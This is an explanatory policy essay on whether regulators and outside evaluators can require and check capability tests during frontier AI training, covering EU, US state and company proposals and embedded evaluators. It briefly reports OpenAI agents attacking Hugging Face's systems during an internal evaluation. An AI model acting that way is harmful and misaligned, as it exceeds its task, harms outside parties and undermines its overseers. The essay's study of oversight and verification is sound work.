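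Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks even a genuine pause by one company is too little. He told Axios, for its report *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, that governments should immediately stop the creation of superhuman, autonomous AI systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

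RogerDearnaley illustrated a version of this argument with numbers. If the probability that things go well is about 80 percent when a careful developer leads but only 60 percent when somebody else does, the careful developer makes a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. This assumes the developer is right that it is the careful one, and its rivals may believe the same about themselves. The argument is also about dropping out of the race, whereas a pause of a few weeks need not change who leads, especially if rivals are pausing too, as OpenAI did that autumn.

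Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a positive sign. To her, pacing means developers giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. By this measure, an 11-day pause could be long enough and a six-week pause too short, because length matters less than whether the company met a standard that someone could check. It is much easier to find out how long these pauses lasted than what the companies had to achieve before ending them.

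Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, believed that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. He told Axios that how long such efforts last and how robust they are would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside the company. He also argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, which gives a company a selfish reason to slow down.

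Competition usually discourages companies from pausing. OpenAI has said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and Business Standard reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster rivals. A company that pauses alone bears the competitive harm itself, while the public shares the benefit. It therefore has an incentive to end the pause as soon as it can defend doing so, and in each of these cases the company itself judged when that was.

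## Who outside the company can require or check these tests?

In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "as appropriate, before and during training". No authority could enforce the promise, and because of the words "as appropriate", each company could decide whether a run needed a test. Outsiders have gained some power since then. The European Union can fine developers for neglecting duties that include some testing during development, and Anthropic has let an outside team work in its offices. But the EU's rules do not set a date on which a developer must test an unfinished model.

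### From Seoul to a disclosure list

Two other Seoul commitments are relevant to testing during a run. The companies said they would develop a model further only if they judged its remaining risks would stay below their thresholds. They also promised to disclose publicly how they carried out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. In those cases, they were still to share more detail with "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

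In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) turned these commitments into a list of facts a developer could disclose before a run. The list includes the expected dates and compute, the kinds of training data, the location of the computing cluster, the security measures and the capability level the company expects. The most useful items for checking interim tests would be how the company will monitor capabilities during training, and which teams will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

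An outsider could check some of these facts against each other. The length of a run, its compute and the size of its dataset should roughly fit the capability the company predicts, and a mismatch would be reason to ask questions. Belfield would keep some details from the public. For example, a developer might publicly confirm that its security is adequate but tell only its government what protections it has. He expects little extra paperwork, because a company planning such an expensive run already has the information.

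The proposal mainly covers disclosure before training starts. Outsiders could compare a plan filed then with later events, but someone would still have to report during or after the run whether the tests took place. A 2023 US executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training runs and safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

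### What the European code expects during development

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has such risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act's duties still bind developers that have not signed.

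A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that its model will reach it. A 100-day run of 5 × 10^26 operations would pass the threshold on day 2. Developers plan such runs in advance, so the notice is normally due around the start of training.

Signatories also have to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must describe and justify the trigger points at which the developer will run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout the model's life. The code allows triggers based on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute, or the tools and permissions a model has. The developer chooses among them, so one company could test each time compute doubles and another only when pretraining ends.

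These lighter evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations, which in most cases include using independent outside evaluators. If the results are worrying, the developer has to look more closely or carry out a full risk assessment. It must carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market in any case. Signatories also promise to continue development only if they find the risks acceptable, though they decide what counts as acceptable.

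The AI Office does not automatically receive each interim result. The main report on a model is due when the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. Developers must keep records of their evaluations and hand them over on request. If a developer tests a checkpoint three weeks late, the office may find out months afterwards, and only if it asks for the right records.

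Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A missed test would be easiest to prove if the framework set a numerical trigger. The Commission's strongest remedies apply to models on the European market, so it probably has little power over a model that a company outside Europe uses only internally.

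OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both the company's public summary for the EU and its framework under Californian law, shows how loosely a developer can describe its testing schedule. It says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development". It specifies a set of evaluations before deployment but gives no trigger points for earlier ones. The fuller version sent to the AI Office may include those trigger points, as the code requires, but the public cannot check.

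### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much they used outside evaluators when they release a new model. The law does not require a capability test at any point in training.

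Some of the law's provisions apply before release. A large developer's published framework must explain how it protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using models internally. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. Whether the law covers the earliest checkpoints is debatable, because the example run would not pass 10^26 operations until day 20.

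A large developer must also follow the framework it publishes. The state's attorney general could sue a developer that promised to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and then skipped a test, but would have little to sue over if the framework promised tests only "where appropriate". SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to avoid specific promises. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is about the rent of the example's cluster for three hours and twenty minutes.

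New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it too relies on published frameworks and disclosures at release. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California gives them 15 days in most cases. A high score on a dangerous-capability test is not an incident, so developers would not normally have to report it by either deadline.

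Anthropic and OpenAI both support Illinois' SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups it with the other two as a transparency bill and mentions no duty to test models during training.

| Instrument | At or before release | Before the model is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Assess risks throughout a model's life | Assess risks "as appropriate"; no enforcement |
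| EU AI Act and code of practice | Full risk assessment and a report to the AI Office | Early notice to the Commission; lighter tests at triggers the developer chooses |
| California SB 53 | Published framework and summary of risk assessments | Protection of unreleased weights; regular summaries of internal risks |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same, from January 2027 | Largely the same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency duties | No testing duty reported |

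OpenAI now wants stricter laws. In September 2026, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules with common tests and independent assessment (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also endorsed California's SB 813, which would designate organisations qualified to assess AI risks. The bill had by then passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's decision. An official list of assessors would help any government that wanted tests during training, but it would not by itself give the assessors access to a checkpoint.

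### How far outsiders get in during training

Outside testers have mostly become involved at the end of development. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the first joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes, in 2024, as a pre-deployment evaluation. There have been exceptions, such as the o1 snapshots OpenAI gave outside experts that year, but the developer chose which versions to share and when.

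Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can discover that by testing the weights. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it is preparing to offer embedded evaluators, but its point about timing is sound. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any release test could have stopped them.

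In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). Wallstreetcn, which carried 卜's account of OpenAI's safety cases, reported in a 23 September headline that OpenAI would allow third-party safety assessments during training and development.

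Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic considers access to training and safeguards necessary, and that staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment.

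METR does not need Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. Anthropic can insist on removing passages in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what the passage contained. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs permission to publish.

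At OpenAI, the main outside work on record is the pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, which examined internal systems and did not assess the capabilities of a partly trained model. Neither company has yet published an outside evaluator's confirmation that a particular interim test was done on time.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Amodei's second essay on pacing announced the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run and proposed five principles for legislation. In June Anthropic had compared its preferred system to the inspection of aircraft before they enter service. Under the November proposals, as summarised in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a developer would have to assess risks at release and also earlier, when it starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using the model internally.

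Government agencies or licensed third parties would also test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could follow a defined procedure to block its release, internal use or further training. Developers would have to accept embedded evaluators and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. The responsible agency could extend the wait.

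The last principle would let the authorities stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. The agency would set the thresholds. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable, but preferred the capability rule.

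A risk assessment at the start of a run cannot be an interim capability assessment, because the new model does not exist yet and the developer has to forecast its capabilities from earlier models, the planned compute and any changes in method. The forecast can show whether security is good enough for the model the company expects to build, but it cannot detect unexpected capabilities that appear during the run. The authorities could use their power to stop training in that case only if somebody measured the model's capabilities while training continued. The published summaries give no required frequency for these measurements.

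OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each agreed threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI would use perplexity and other tests to decide when a model had reached a threshold.

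OpenAI's proposed perplexity thresholds could produce real interim checks, because engineers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining. If the next threshold fell mid-run, the developer would have to stop there or present its evidence in time. But companies calculate perplexity differently, and it misses gains from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that OpenAI specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass the first check. UA.News found no explanation of the government's role or of what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

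Amodei's plan includes an authority that could stop a training run, but it doesn't make clear when tests would take place during the run. OpenAI's plan includes a possible trigger for tests but no one to enforce them. A law could combine the authority with the trigger, though it would need another trigger for the start of reinforcement learning.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects AI legislation to become more likely when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may resist. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would go much further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control. To enforce a ban, the government would still need to know when a model in training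 was approaching the forbidden level.

### Objections to outside checks

Trade secrets have caused the most trouble in practice. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The details a company most wants to protect, such as its training methods, may be the ones a reviewer needs to judge a risk. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will try to share this information when the stakes justify doing so. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

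These measures reduce the conflict over technical details but do not remove it. Confirming the date of a test is much easier, because a reviewer can publish, for example, that effective compute had grown fourfold by 3 March and that testing began the same day, without revealing total compute or how the company achieved it.

Outside access can also make unreleased weights easier to steal. This is a good argument against sending checkpoints to a dozen organisations, but a weaker one against letting evaluators work on the company's own hardware under the same restrictions as staff. A reviewer who only needs to confirm that a test happened can use the logs, without access to the weights.

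The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," security specialist Jacob Krell says in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (Global Security Mag). He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Six people would need seven weeks just to read every transcript from the basic test suite, which supports his view. But they could check the dates of every major test and examine a sample of transcripts in detail. Krell treats the arrangement as a pilot and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable, which seems right.

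Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article, argues against slowing development at all. It compares AI companies to pharmaceutical laboratories, which may experiment with dangerous compounds as long as regulators test a drug before it reaches pharmacies. The comparison works for harms that depend on public access, but less well for a model that can attack outside systems from within the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did.

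The cost of delay is still a serious concern if training has to wait for official approval. If an agency took 20 business days to review one interim result, the example run would have to stop for about two weeks, at a cost of $112 million. Evaluators who already work inside the company can avoid much of this delay because they don't have to negotiate access each time.

Rivals who are not bound by the rules may overtake those who are. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. A federal law would at least bind American competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can restrain China in other ways, such as chip controls, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This argument depends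 on the lead lasting, so it is more convincing for a two-week test than for a wait of several months.

Critics also suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Its June proposal makes this less likely, since it would cover Anthropic but exempt small rivals. The rules would apply only to developers that use more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

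### What would confirm that a test happened on time?

Under a fourfold rule, the first test of the example run is due on day 25. A dated report that the model passed would not show that the company had followed the rule, because the testers might have used a checkpoint from day 15, started on day 40, or tested one branch of the run while a more capable branch continued training.

| Evidence | What it would show |
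|---|---|
| The trigger and the way of measuring it, lodged with an outsider before the run | When the test was due, by a rule the developer could not quietly change |
| Compute logs and the start date of each training stage | When the run reached the trigger |
| A cryptographic fingerprint of the checkpoint, lodged on the day of saving | Which weights existed on that day |
| Test logs with dates, the same fingerprint, and the tools and attempts allowed | That testers examined those weights, when, and how hard they tried |
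| A dated decision, with any pause or change in security | Whether the company acted before the buffer ran out |
| A list of all large runs and branches | That the developer did not leave out a more capable model |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights. Changing the weights changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, so a developer could give it to an auditor or even publish it. The list of runs is the hardest item to verify from outside, because a company can leave a run off the list. An evaluator could compare the list with records of how the company used its chips.

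METR's team at Anthropic may already be able to see much of this evidence. Anthropic's published policy does not set a deadline for the tests, but the company signed the European code, so the framework it gives the AI Office should contain trigger points for them. If Anthropic published those trigger points, METR could check whether each test was done on time.
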